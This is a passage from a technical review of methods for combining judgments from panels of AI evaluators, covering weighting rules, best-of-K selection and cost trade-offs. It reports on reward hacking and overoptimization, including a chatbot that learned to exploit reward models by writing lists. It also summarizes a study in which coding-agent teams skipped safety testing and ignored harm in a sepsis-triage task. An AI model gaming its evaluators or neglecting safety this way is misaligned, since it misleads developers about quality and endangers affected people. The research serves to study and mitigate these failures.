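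*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) recommends the geometric median for evaluators that score several qualities at once. This method treats each evaluator's scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. The calculation starts from the mean, then repeatedly takes a weighted average in which each point's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. If most evaluators give about 2.5 for both accuracy and clarity, and one gives 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, that evaluator's point is far from the others and gets little weight, even though both scores are possible.

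Acharya and colleagues tested the rule on panels of three by corrupting some of the scores. When they replaced 30% of the evaluators' ratings with random combinations of the lowest and highest possible scores, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the mean's for a panel of small models. With another kind of corruption, the mean's error was up to 540 times the geometric median's, but a simple range check would have caught those scores, which were far outside the permitted range. On uncorrupted scores, the geometric median was typically about 1% worse than the mean, and at most 6.4% worse.

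How much this protection helps depends on how often real evaluators fail in such ways. Unreadable replies made up 0.6% of verdicts on one dataset and 3.4% on another, though the rate reached 33% for the smallest model. A developer can treat an unreadable reply as a missing verdict, which removes the fault before the verdicts are combined. If most of the panel is wrong in the same direction, a median of any kind will be wrong too, as it often was on the learner essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment.

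### Estimating accuracy without labels

Weighted voting requires each evaluator's error rates, which normally come from reference labels. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates them from the verdicts alone:

1. Assign each output a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct and calculate each evaluator's miss rate and false-alarm rate, as well as the share of bad outputs.
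3. Put these rates into the formula for weighted votes to get a new probability that each output is bad.
4. Recalculate the rates with these probabilities in place of the labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

This may look circular, but agreement rates do contain information about accuracy if errors are independent. Take the simplest case, in which good and bad outputs are equally common and each evaluator is equally accurate on both. Two evaluators with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $c_{12}$ satisfies $2c_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$. Three evaluators give three such equations, which together imply

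$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}.$$

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of outputs, the accuracies come out as 90%, 80% and 70%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the method also has to assume that most evaluators are better than chance.)

Now suppose the first evaluator is right 90% of the time, and the other two are near-copies of each other that are each right 70% of the time and agree on 95% of outputs. The first agrees with each of them on 66%. The formula now estimates the first evaluator's accuracy at 67% and each copy's at 97%. When the copies outvote the first evaluator, the method assigns their verdict a 99.9% probability of being right, but the verdict is right only 21% of the time. The method cannot distinguish agreement due to shared mistakes from agreement due to accuracy, so the copies' shared mistakes raise their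 estimated accuracy.

Dawid and Skene's method has had mixed results on real panels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of 11 to 20 small models on six datasets with two possible verdicts. The method beat a majority vote on three of the datasets, by up to 10.5 points. On two datasets in which the models chose between pairs of responses, PKU-Better and PKU-Safer, it reached 55% while a majority vote reached 70%. A developer without labels would not know which method would do better on their own data.

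*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, applies a related method to comparisons between outputs. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a strength and predicts how often one output beats another from the difference in their strengths. The method adds a parameter for each evaluator that describes how sharply its choices follow these differences, and estimates both the strengths and the parameters from the comparisons. This consistently beat averaging on benchmarks of generated text. An evaluator's estimated parameter was strongly correlated with how rarely its choices were circular, as when it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But an evaluator that always prefers the longer text never makes circular choices either, so consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

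### When the pattern of votes is the evidence

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each kind of output $y$ (good or bad), it gives the probability of a set of votes as

$$P(r \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} r_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} r_j r_k\Big).$$

Here $h_j$ describes how inclined evaluator $j$ is to reject, and $W_{jk}$ is positive if evaluators $j$ and $k$ tend to reject together. The verdict depends on whether the observed votes are more probable for a bad output or a good one, after allowing for how common bad and good outputs are. If the $W$ terms are the same for good and bad outputs, they cancel, leaving a weighted vote. If they differ, the verdict also depends on which evaluators agree with each other.

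As an extreme case, suppose nine evaluators always give the same verdict on a bad output, and are equally likely to all accept or all reject it. On a good output, each evaluator independently has an even chance of accepting or rejecting. Every evaluator then rejects half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so a single vote is uninformative. But all nine agree on a good output only once in 256 times, so nine identical verdicts, even nine acceptances, are a strong sign of a bad output. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a milder version of this. As the panel grows, the error of a rule that uses the pattern of votes falls to zero, while a rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common label. They also prove that a gap between the two rules can remain when each evaluator is individually better than chance.

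In their numerical example with three evaluators, the first and third agree about 93% of the time. For one pattern of votes, a rule that assumes independence gives one label a probability of 97%, but the true probability is 4%. The example is rather contrived, because two of the evaluators are wrong far more often than right, and this pattern occurs on only about one output in 400. Across all eight possible patterns, the rule that assumes independence is right 84% of the time and the best rule 86%.

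The gains on real data were larger. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. None of the rules in the table used reference labels.

| Combining rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, independence assumed | 82% | 72% | 61% |
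| Ising model, same dependence for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different dependence for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

This comparison doesn't show whether any of the rules beats the best single evaluator. The most flexible model needs a lot of data. With six evaluators it has 43 numbers to estimate, and Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled outputs. With 32 evaluators it would have 1,057 numbers to estimate.

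### Separating quality from shared biases

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, assumes that evaluators' scores depend on the output's quality and on a few hidden influences that affect many evaluators, such as a preference for long answers. It first uses the way scores vary together to separate links between particular evaluators from influences on the whole panel. It then assumes that the strongest panel-wide influence is quality and weights each evaluator by how closely its scores follow that influence. A second version, for data that fall into distinct classes, uses patterns across three groups of evaluators.

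The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest influence on the verdicts. If most of a panel responds more to length than to quality, the method could measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had a lower average error than all four alternatives, and its improvement over the best alternative ranged from 3% to 25%. The headline figure of 26.8% less error is a comparison with the majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback, where CARE's error was only about 8% below that of another existing rule. On the six datasets with two possible verdicts, the second version beat a majority vote on all six, by 3 to 21 points, but the first version did worse than a majority vote on three.

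### Keeping weak evaluators and calibrating the result

When reference labels are available, a developer can use them to choose the best evaluators or to calibrate the combined score. Calibrating means adjusting the score so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs scored as 80% likely to be bad are bad. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Yanran Li (2026) compared the two uses on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 evaluators.

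Without calibration, dropping the weak evaluators gave better results. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the three most accurate evaluators together were right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five on all four benchmarks, as measured by log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, where lower is better). On RewardBench 2, log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. The only exception in the main comparisons was that the top ten did slightly better than the full panel on one benchmark.

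This makes sense in principle, because a rule based on exact knowledge of how the evaluators' errors behave could never do worse with another evaluator. It could give the extra verdict no weight. But the results look too good. A log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, although the benchmark's original evaluators were right only 54% to 84% of the time. Calibrating the plain majority vote raised its accuracy there from 70% to 100%, although calibration can do little more than move the cutoff between the two answers.

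Most likely, the data listed the correct response in the same position for nearly every pair, so the calibration step could learn to always choose that position. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about weak evaluators. Repeating it with the two responses in random order would show whether the advantage is real.

### How much a better rule can recover

These gains seem to conflict with *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where standard rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. The 11% is from AlphaNLI, where Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, while the prediction for independent votes was 96.3%. This is also a 7% reduction in errors, which is close to CARE's 8% improvement over the best alternative on UltraFeedback.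 Log loss can improve without any verdict changing, for example when a panel that is right 80% of the time stops reporting 99% confidence. The largest gains from the geometric median came in tests where the experimenters had added faults.

The other part is how the rules used labels. Accuracy weighting used them to estimate one number per evaluator, and the weights barely differed because the nine models were about equally accurate on MNLI. Labels could also show how the whole panel errs. On MNLI, for instance, when all nine models made the same mistake, they often chose "contradiction", which made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. A rule fitted to labelled examples could therefore require more than a narrow majority for that answer. Rules that work without labels, such as CARE and the Ising model, can't distinguish a mistake that every evaluator makes from a correct unanimous verdict,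 unless the pattern of votes reveals the difference, as in the coin-toss example.

Kohli argues that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel worth about two, and that methods like CARE face the same limit. This is too strong as a general claim about combining rules, because the coin-toss example shows that a pattern of votes can be informative when the individual votes are not. But nobody has shown that the nine models' verdicts contain such patterns, and the experiment included neither CARE nor an Ising model. Applying both to the same verdicts would be a fair test. To match the best single model, they would have to do better than every rule reported for SNLI (84.2% for the model against 77.7% for the best rule), AlphaNLI (91.2% against 89.5%) and RewardBench (95.5% against 92.7%).

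### Separate verdicts or discussion

All of these rules combine verdicts that evaluators reach separately. Evaluators can also see each other's arguments and revise their verdicts, as in debates between models. Acharya and colleagues point out that this deliberately makes the evaluators' verdicts depend on one another, in the hope that deliberation will correct errors.

Discussion helps when correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, which is doubtful when the evaluators share the same misconception. With the three independent evaluators from the start of this section, 9.6% of bad outputs and 24.3% of good ones receive exactly one objection, which a majority vote overrules. If discussion means that a lone objector changes the others' verdicts half the time when it is right and a tenth of the time when it is wrong, misses fall from 10.4% to 5.6% and false alarms rise from 2.8%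 to 5.2%. If it changes their verdicts half the time whether or not it is right, false alarms rise to about 15%.

Discussion may also make evaluators less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but the cost goal made this impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

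Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Having agents review each other's work did not eliminate this difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

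These teams were building software, and each coder was responsible for only one part, so the study is indirect evidence about panels that judge a finished output. It still suggests giving every evaluator the whole output and full responsibility for the verdict, without mentioning that others will check it. A developer who wants discussion can record each evaluator's verdict first and let the evaluators discuss only the outputs they disagree on. With reference labels for some of those outputs, the developer can check whether the discussion corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

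## Using a panel to choose among candidate outputs

Developers also use evaluators to choose among outputs. In best-of-$K$ selection, the system writes $K$ candidate answers to the same prompt, the evaluators score them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Training with a reward model is similar, because it adjusts a language model to write outputs that score highly.

An evaluator's error rate on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to its error rate on the outputs it picks. Suppose it accepts 5% of bad answers, and the system can't solve a particular problem. If the system writes one answer, the evaluator has a 5% chance of accepting it. If the system writes 32 and the evaluator's errors on them are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A majority vote of three such evaluators, also with independent errors, reduces this to 21%. But if 2% of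 the answers contain a flaw that all three overlook, the chance is at least 48%.

When an evaluator scores several candidates, the one with the highest score is likely to be one that it overrated. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had reward models choose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. Other reward models, which differed only in the random seeds used in training, then scored the chosen summaries. With two summaries to choose from, the model that made the choice scored its pick 0.15 points higher than the others did. With 64, the gap was 0.53 points.

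Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting an evaluator's errors instead of by doing the task well. It doesn't require intent, because picking the highest-scoring of many random candidates is enough. In severe cases, which researchers call overoptimization, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how far averaging a panel's scores protects against choosing a bad candidate that evaluators overrate. They split each member's error on a candidate into the panel's average error and the member's deviation from that average. Suppose a candidate deserves a 5 and four evaluators give it 8, 7, 7 and 6. The average error is 2, and the deviations are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The deviations cancel in the mean, so only the average error can help a bad candidate win.

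Discarding candidates on which the evaluators disagree doesn't protect against a flaw they all miss, because disagreement reflects only how their scores differ. If all four had given the candidate a 7, they would have agreed perfectly and overrated it just as much.

The scores can't reveal the average error either. A candidate that deserves a 5 and gets four 7s looks exactly like one that deserves a 7 and gets four 7s. Afrin and Shihab's general proof is short. If $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ is evaluator $j$'s error, then for any number $h$, the score is

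$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

Raising the true quality by $h$ and lowering every error by $h$ leaves all the scores unchanged. To estimate the shared error, a developer therefore needs either outside information, such as an exact check of some answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### How much the winner is overrated

Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's average error across candidates for the same prompt. If very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's expected overrating is at most

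$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

(Any amount that the panel adds to every candidate's score comes on top of this, but it doesn't affect which one wins.)

The proof uses the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the $K$ errors $z_1, \dots, z_K$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$E[\max_k z_k] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} E[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

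The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is one of the terms in the sum. The second uses the assumption about large errors, which implies that each term is at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

With 32 candidates, $\log K$ is 3.47, so a single evaluator whose errors have a variance of 1 can overrate the winner by at most 2.63 on average. Averaging the scores of four independent evaluators reduces the error variance $v$ to 0.25 and the bound to 1.32. If their errors have a correlation of 0.65, $v$ is (1 + 3 × 0.65)/4 = 0.74 and the bound is 2.26. The four evaluators are then equivalent to only 1.36 independent ones.

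These are upper limits. The actual averages are easy to calculate if errors and true quality are normally distributed and independent of each other. The table assumes that true quality also has a variance of 1 and measures it relative to the average candidate.

| Panel | Bound on overrating | Average overrating | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
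| Four, error correlation 0.65 | 2.26 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| Four, independent errors | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Perfect evaluator | 0 | 0 | 2.07 |

A panel reduces overrating of the winning output more than it improves that output's quality. Going from one evaluator to four independent ones lowers the average overrating by 1.00 and raises the winner's quality by 0.39. When the evaluators' errors are correlated, overrating falls by about 0.3 and quality rises by about 0.1. A panel is therefore more useful to a developer who wants a trustworthy score for the winner than to one who only wants a better winner.

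The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. For one evaluator, it rises from 2.63 with 32 candidates to 3.72 with 1,024. This slow growth depends on the assumption that very large errors are rare. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a flaw that earns it an enormous undeserved score. A search through 32 candidates includes one about 3% of the time, while a search through 12,500 almost always does. The true quality of the chosen output can then fall as candidates are added, which never happens in the model behind the table.

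### An experiment with 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five evaluators, counting single evaluators as panels. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They used 200 of the problems to set up the combining rules and estimate error variances, and the other 120 to measure the results.

The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its average member (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overrating by 0.107, far more than chance would explain. As in the calculation above, overrating fell by more than quality rose.

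No combining rule clearly picked better answers than the plain mean, which chose a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting by error covariance each got 13. CARE, the method described earlier for separating quality from shared biases, got 11. The evaluator that had looked best beforehand got 9, but the difference is too small to show that the panel beats its best member. A perfect evaluator would have got 44, so every rule missed most of the available correct answers.

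The language model that wrote the answers solves only 3% of these problems on a typical attempt, so the evaluators were mostly searching for one or two correct answers among 32. Results could be quite different for a system that is usually right. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use real data to calculate a guaranteed limit on overrating, but with 80 problems the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of candidates.

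### Earlier experiments with reward models

Two studies from 2023 tested panels of reward models and reached different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seed, and treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the true quality. When choosing among up to 12,500 candidates, the panels achieved about 30% better final quality than the average single model, and about 75% better when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

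With wrong labels, however, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization. Taking the lowest score avoided it, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one evaluator doesn't overrate a bad answer, whereas a single huge score can dominate a mean. Afrin and Shihab found no such advantage over the mean, perhaps because a search through 32 candidates rarely turns up an answer that one evaluator wildly overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used up to 64 candidates, also found that the mean was the best or close to the best in most comparisons.

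Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how different a panel's members need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. On Reddit summaries, the panel's pick from 64 candidates beat the original system's summary 90.0% of the time when the members had different pretraining and 87.3% when they shared it. A single reward model's pick won 85.3% of the time on average. The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the panel's errors.

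Even the more varied panel didn't prevent reward hacking when Eisenstein and colleagues used it to train a language model. A chatbot trained to be helpful began writing about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models all seem to have learned to score them higher without support from the data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers.

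*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As a panel grows, training against its mean score leads to the model that would be best if the members' average bias were correct.

### Thirty-three evaluators and a hundred candidates

The largest gains from using a panel to select outputs come from Weaver, a method that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges. It converts their scores to yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful evaluators, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from their patterns of agreement, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions.

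Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% a perfect evaluator would have reached.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' main comparison overstates the importance of the weighting. Their plain mean reached only 69.1%, but it used just ten reward models from the top of a leaderboard. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *FUSE*, using both a plain mean of the full set of evaluators and their own weighting method, also called FUSE, which needs no labels. The table averages their results over the same four benchmarks.

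| How the answer is chosen | Answers by Llama 70B | Answers by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.2% | 47.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.6% | 57.8% |
| Best single evaluator, picked in hindsight | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Plain mean of all evaluators | 82.4% | 65.7% |
| Weaver | 85.7% | 68.6% |
| FUSE | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| Perfect evaluator | 90.5% | 97.4% |

For the larger Llama model, the plain mean improves on a random choice by 14 points, compared with 17 for Weaver, and beats the best single evaluator by more than 4 points. For the smaller model, the mean does worse than the best evaluator, and Weaver only matches it. The smaller model also leaves much more room for improvement, because at least one of its 100 answers is nearly always right but the evaluators often fail to find it.

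Lee and colleagues also ran two harder tests, with opposite results for the plain mean. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 answers to each of 649 very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and seven models evaluated them. Choosing an answer at random was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% using the plain mean, 53.5% using the best evaluator and 54.3% using FUSE. The mean was therefore no better than random choice, and FUSE gained only about two points.

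On 123 problems adapted from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the plain mean of nine evaluators reached 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for the best single evaluator and 53.3% for a random choice. The evaluators were similarly accurate and made nearly independent errors, the conditions under which a plain mean should work best. However, the lead over the best evaluator is only five problems.

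Evaluating 100 answers with the full Weaver panel took about 35 exaFLOPs per question (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), many times the compute needed to write them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the panel's combined score. On science questions, it kept 98% of Weaver's performance and added 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on other kinds of questions.

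### Twenty prompts for two models

Building a panel from many prompts is simpler than collecting 33 models. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) created 20 evaluators by giving two inexpensive models different instructions, such as checking the logic, the units or each step in turn. Each evaluator approved or rejected every candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals won. For each subject, the researchers used the subset of evaluators that had worked best on separate questions.

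When a panel chose among 16 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it solved 66.0% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 61.7% for a single trained reward model and 59.0% for choosing the most common answer. With candidates from the stronger GPT-4o, the panel came last at 76.3%, behind the most common answer at 77.3% and the reward model at 80.7%.

Lifshitz and colleagues also compared the varied evaluators with the same number of calls to the best single evaluator. The varied set did better in seven of eight comparisons, but its gains on the larger test, of 300 questions, were only 0.4 to 2.3 points. This fits the earlier evidence that changing the prompt does little to make a model's errors independent.

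The panel's advantage grew with the number of candidates. With 256 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it reached 69% on the mathematics problems, while the other two methods levelled off at around 61%. But every evaluator must be called for each candidate, so 20 evaluators and 256 candidates would require 5,120 calls for one problem. On a small budget, the panel did worse than the simpler methods because the evaluator calls left less of the budget for candidates.

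### Solving the problem instead of reading the answer

Evaluators can also solve the problem themselves without seeing the candidates. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies each answer a question once, and then picked the candidate whose final answer matched the panel's most common answer. A persuasive but wrong explanation can't sway such a panel, because its members never read it. The method only works when software can compare the answers, as with numbers or multiple-choice options.

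Liu compared this with four trained evaluators, including two process reward models, which score each step of a solution. All of them chose from the same 12 answers by Qwen3-235B.

| How the answer is chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best process reward model | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
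| Best of the four trained evaluators | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Four models solving the problem | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect evaluator | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The panel never did worse than the best trained evaluator, but its leads were small: five of 500 problems on MATH-500, one of 30 on AIME 2025 and seven of 198 on GPQA. All of these leads could be due to chance.

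Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. On MMLU-Pro, even a perfect choice among Qwen3-235B's 12 answers would have been right only 48.9% of the time. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study, a single answer from the older and smaller Llama 3.3 70B was right 69.9% of the time on questions from the same benchmark. Liu's software may have cut off or misread many answers. If so, the multiple-choice results, including those on GPQA, are weak evidence about how well the method works. The MATH-500 scores look normal.

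Shared mistakes limit this method too. On MATH-500, all four models gave the same answer on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Liu found that the unanimous errors on GPQA often came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

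The panel needs no training data, but each of its four models has to write a full solution, while a reward model only has to read each candidate. Liu reduced the average to 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH-500 by consulting the third and fourth models only when the first two disagreed. Liu acknowledges that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

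## Cost and the size of the consequences

A natural argument for using several evaluators is that the stakes are high. If a bad output could harm a patient or delete a company's data, a few more cents of checking seem obviously worthwhile. The argument needs three premises, and each can fail even when the stakes are high:

- The loss that the extra evaluators can be expected to prevent is larger than their cost.
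- They catch more of the errors that do the most damage, not just more errors on average.
- The same money would not prevent more damage if the developer spent it on something else.

### When extra evaluators pay for themselves

Suppose a share $\pi$ of outputs is bad, and extra evaluators change the miss rate from $m_0$ to $m_1$ and the false-alarm rate from $f_0$ to $f_1$. If a miss costs $L_m$, a false alarm costs $L_f$ and the extra evaluators add $c$ to the cost of each output, they pay for themselves when

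$$\pi\,(m_0 - m_1)\,L_m > (1-\pi)\,(f_1 - f_0)\,L_f + c.$$

A panel of evaluators is worth using when the loss from the misses it prevents is greater than the loss from the new false alarms it raises plus the cost of the checks. If the panel makes false alarms rarer, the false-alarm term is negative and counts in the panel's favour.

A large possible loss isn't enough to justify a panel, because the formula multiplies the loss by how often it would occur. If one output in a thousand would do $10,000 of damage and a panel lowers the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the panel prevents an expected $1 of damage per output. If only one output in a million would do that damage, the panel prevents an expected tenth of a cent per output, which is less than many evaluators cost per verdict. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, or 1.2 cents each, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *JEV-as-a-Judge*.

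The cost $c$ also includes delay. GPT-6 Astra's median response time in that study was 1.89 seconds, and 5% of calls took longer than 3.86 seconds. A panel that runs its evaluators at the same time has to wait for the slowest one. With three such evaluators and independent delays, 14% of outputs would wait longer than 3.86 seconds. This delay hardly matters for an overnight test run but may matter to somebody waiting for a chatbot's reply.

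Using one average loss for all errors can give the wrong answer. Suppose a system produces 5,000 bad outputs, of which 4,900 cost $10 each if missed and 100 cost $10,000 each. A single evaluator misses 20% of both kinds. A panel misses only 10% of the cheap errors but still 20% of the expensive ones, perhaps because they involve a fault that no member can detect. The panel cuts the number of misses by 49%, but total losses fall only from $209,800 to $204,900, about 2%. When the cost of errors varies this much, a developer should calculate the left side of the formula separately for each kind of error and add up the results. That requires labelled examples of the expensive kind, which are usually scarce.

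### The price of one more correct verdict

Lail and Markham tested repeated calls on a task where the evaluator had to find the best of four responses, and further improvement quickly became expensive. With GPT-5.4, judging a set of four responses cost $0.0133 with one call per response and $0.0663 with eight, so each additional call per response added about $0.0076 per set.

Going from one call to three raised accuracy from 71.7% to 78.4% and cost an extra 1.5 cents per set, or about $0.23 for each additional correct verdict. Going from three calls to eight added another 3.1 percentage points and cost an extra 3.8 cents per set, or about $1.22 for each additional correct verdict.

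These prices are too low for a developer who would otherwise break ties at random, because much of the gain came from the study counting ties as wrong. Under the study's scoring, going from one call to eight costs $0.54 per additional correct verdict. With random tie-breaking, the same increase costs roughly $1.20 to $2.80 per additional correct verdict, depending on how often the random pick is right.

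A correct verdict can easily be worth more than that, but there may be a cheaper way to get it.

| Evaluator | Calls per response | Cost per set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | $0.013 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | $0.028 | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | $0.066 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | $0.016 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with one sentence of criteria | 8 | $0.016 | 81.5% |

Eight calls to the mini model cost less than three calls to the large model and were at least as accurate, so the three calls are not worth buying, whatever the stakes. Adding one sentence of criteria to the mini model's prompt let it match eight calls to the large model at a quarter of the price. High stakes would justify paying $1.22 for a correct verdict only after the developer has made these cheaper improvements.

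### Choosing a rule by the cost of a miss

The best combining rule also depends on the size of the loss. In the earlier example, three evaluators each miss 20% of bad outputs and wrongly object to 10% of good ones. Suppose 5% of outputs are bad and a false alarm costs $1. The table shows the total loss from errors per 1,000 outputs, excluding the price of the evaluators. In the rows with shared errors, all three evaluators miss the same 10% of bad outputs and object to the same 5% of good ones, as before.

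| Rule | Miss costs $1 | Miss costs $10 | Miss costs $100 | Miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | $105 | $195 | $1,095 | $10,095 |
| Reject if all three object | $25 | $245 | $2,441 | $24,401 |
| Reject if a majority objects | $32 | $79 | $547 | $5,227 |
| Reject if any objects | $258 | $261 | $297 | $657 |
| Majority, some errors shared | $61 | $120 | $709 | $6,598 |
| Any objection, some errors shared | $188 | $233 | $689 | $5,244 |
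| Reject every output | $950 | $950 | $950 | $950 |

If errors are independent and a miss costs $10, a majority vote is the cheapest option. It saves $116 per 1,000 outputs compared with a single evaluator, so adding two evaluators saves money overall if together they cost less than 11.6 cents per output. With shared errors, the limit is 7.5 cents. Two more calls to a model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra would cost 2.4 cents, so adding the two evaluators saves money in either case.

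Compared with a majority vote, rejecting on any objection prevents another 4.8 misses per 1,000 outputs but adds 231 false alarms. If a false alarm costs $1, rejecting on any objection is cheaper than a majority vote once a miss costs more than 231/4.8, or about $48. Requiring all three evaluators to object is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $1.34.

### What more of the same evaluator can't buy

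Shared errors matter most when a miss is very expensive. If a miss costs $1,000 and the errors are independent, rejecting on any objection limits losses to $657 per 1,000 outputs. With shared errors, losses are eight times as high, and the developer would do better to reject everything. That could mean having people do the work instead, if this costs no more than $1 per good output. Rejecting on any objection is cheapest when a miss costs between $48 and $1,731 if errors are independent, but only between $86 and $152 if they are shared.

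Going from three to nine evaluators of the same kind would add 213 false alarms per 1,000 outputs and prevent only 0.06 misses, because almost all the remaining misses are ones that every evaluator makes. If a miss costs $1,000, a fourth evaluator of the same kind is worth about 1.4 cents per output. A different kind of check that catches half of the panel's remaining misses is worth about $2.45 per output, even if it wrongly rejects 10% of the good outputs it checks.

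A test program is often the cheapest way to add a different kind of check. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and a much cheaper evaluator, TypeSafe's JEV, were both right 99–100% of the time on pairs of code samples whose bugs were visible in the text. On programming problems where the evaluator had to work out what the code would do, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 21 points. Running the code settles many such cases at almost no cost. A test program is also less likely to miss the same errors as a model, unless that model wrote the tests.

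A human reviewer costs far more than a model but can look things up. When JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged 200 chatbot responses for false statements without any reference text, they matched the human labels only 54–56% of the time, against 50% for guessing, yet their average confidence was 91–96%. A panel of these models would have added little except more confidence. A human reviewer who checks the facts has information that the models lacked, but one who only reads the response may make the same mistakes.

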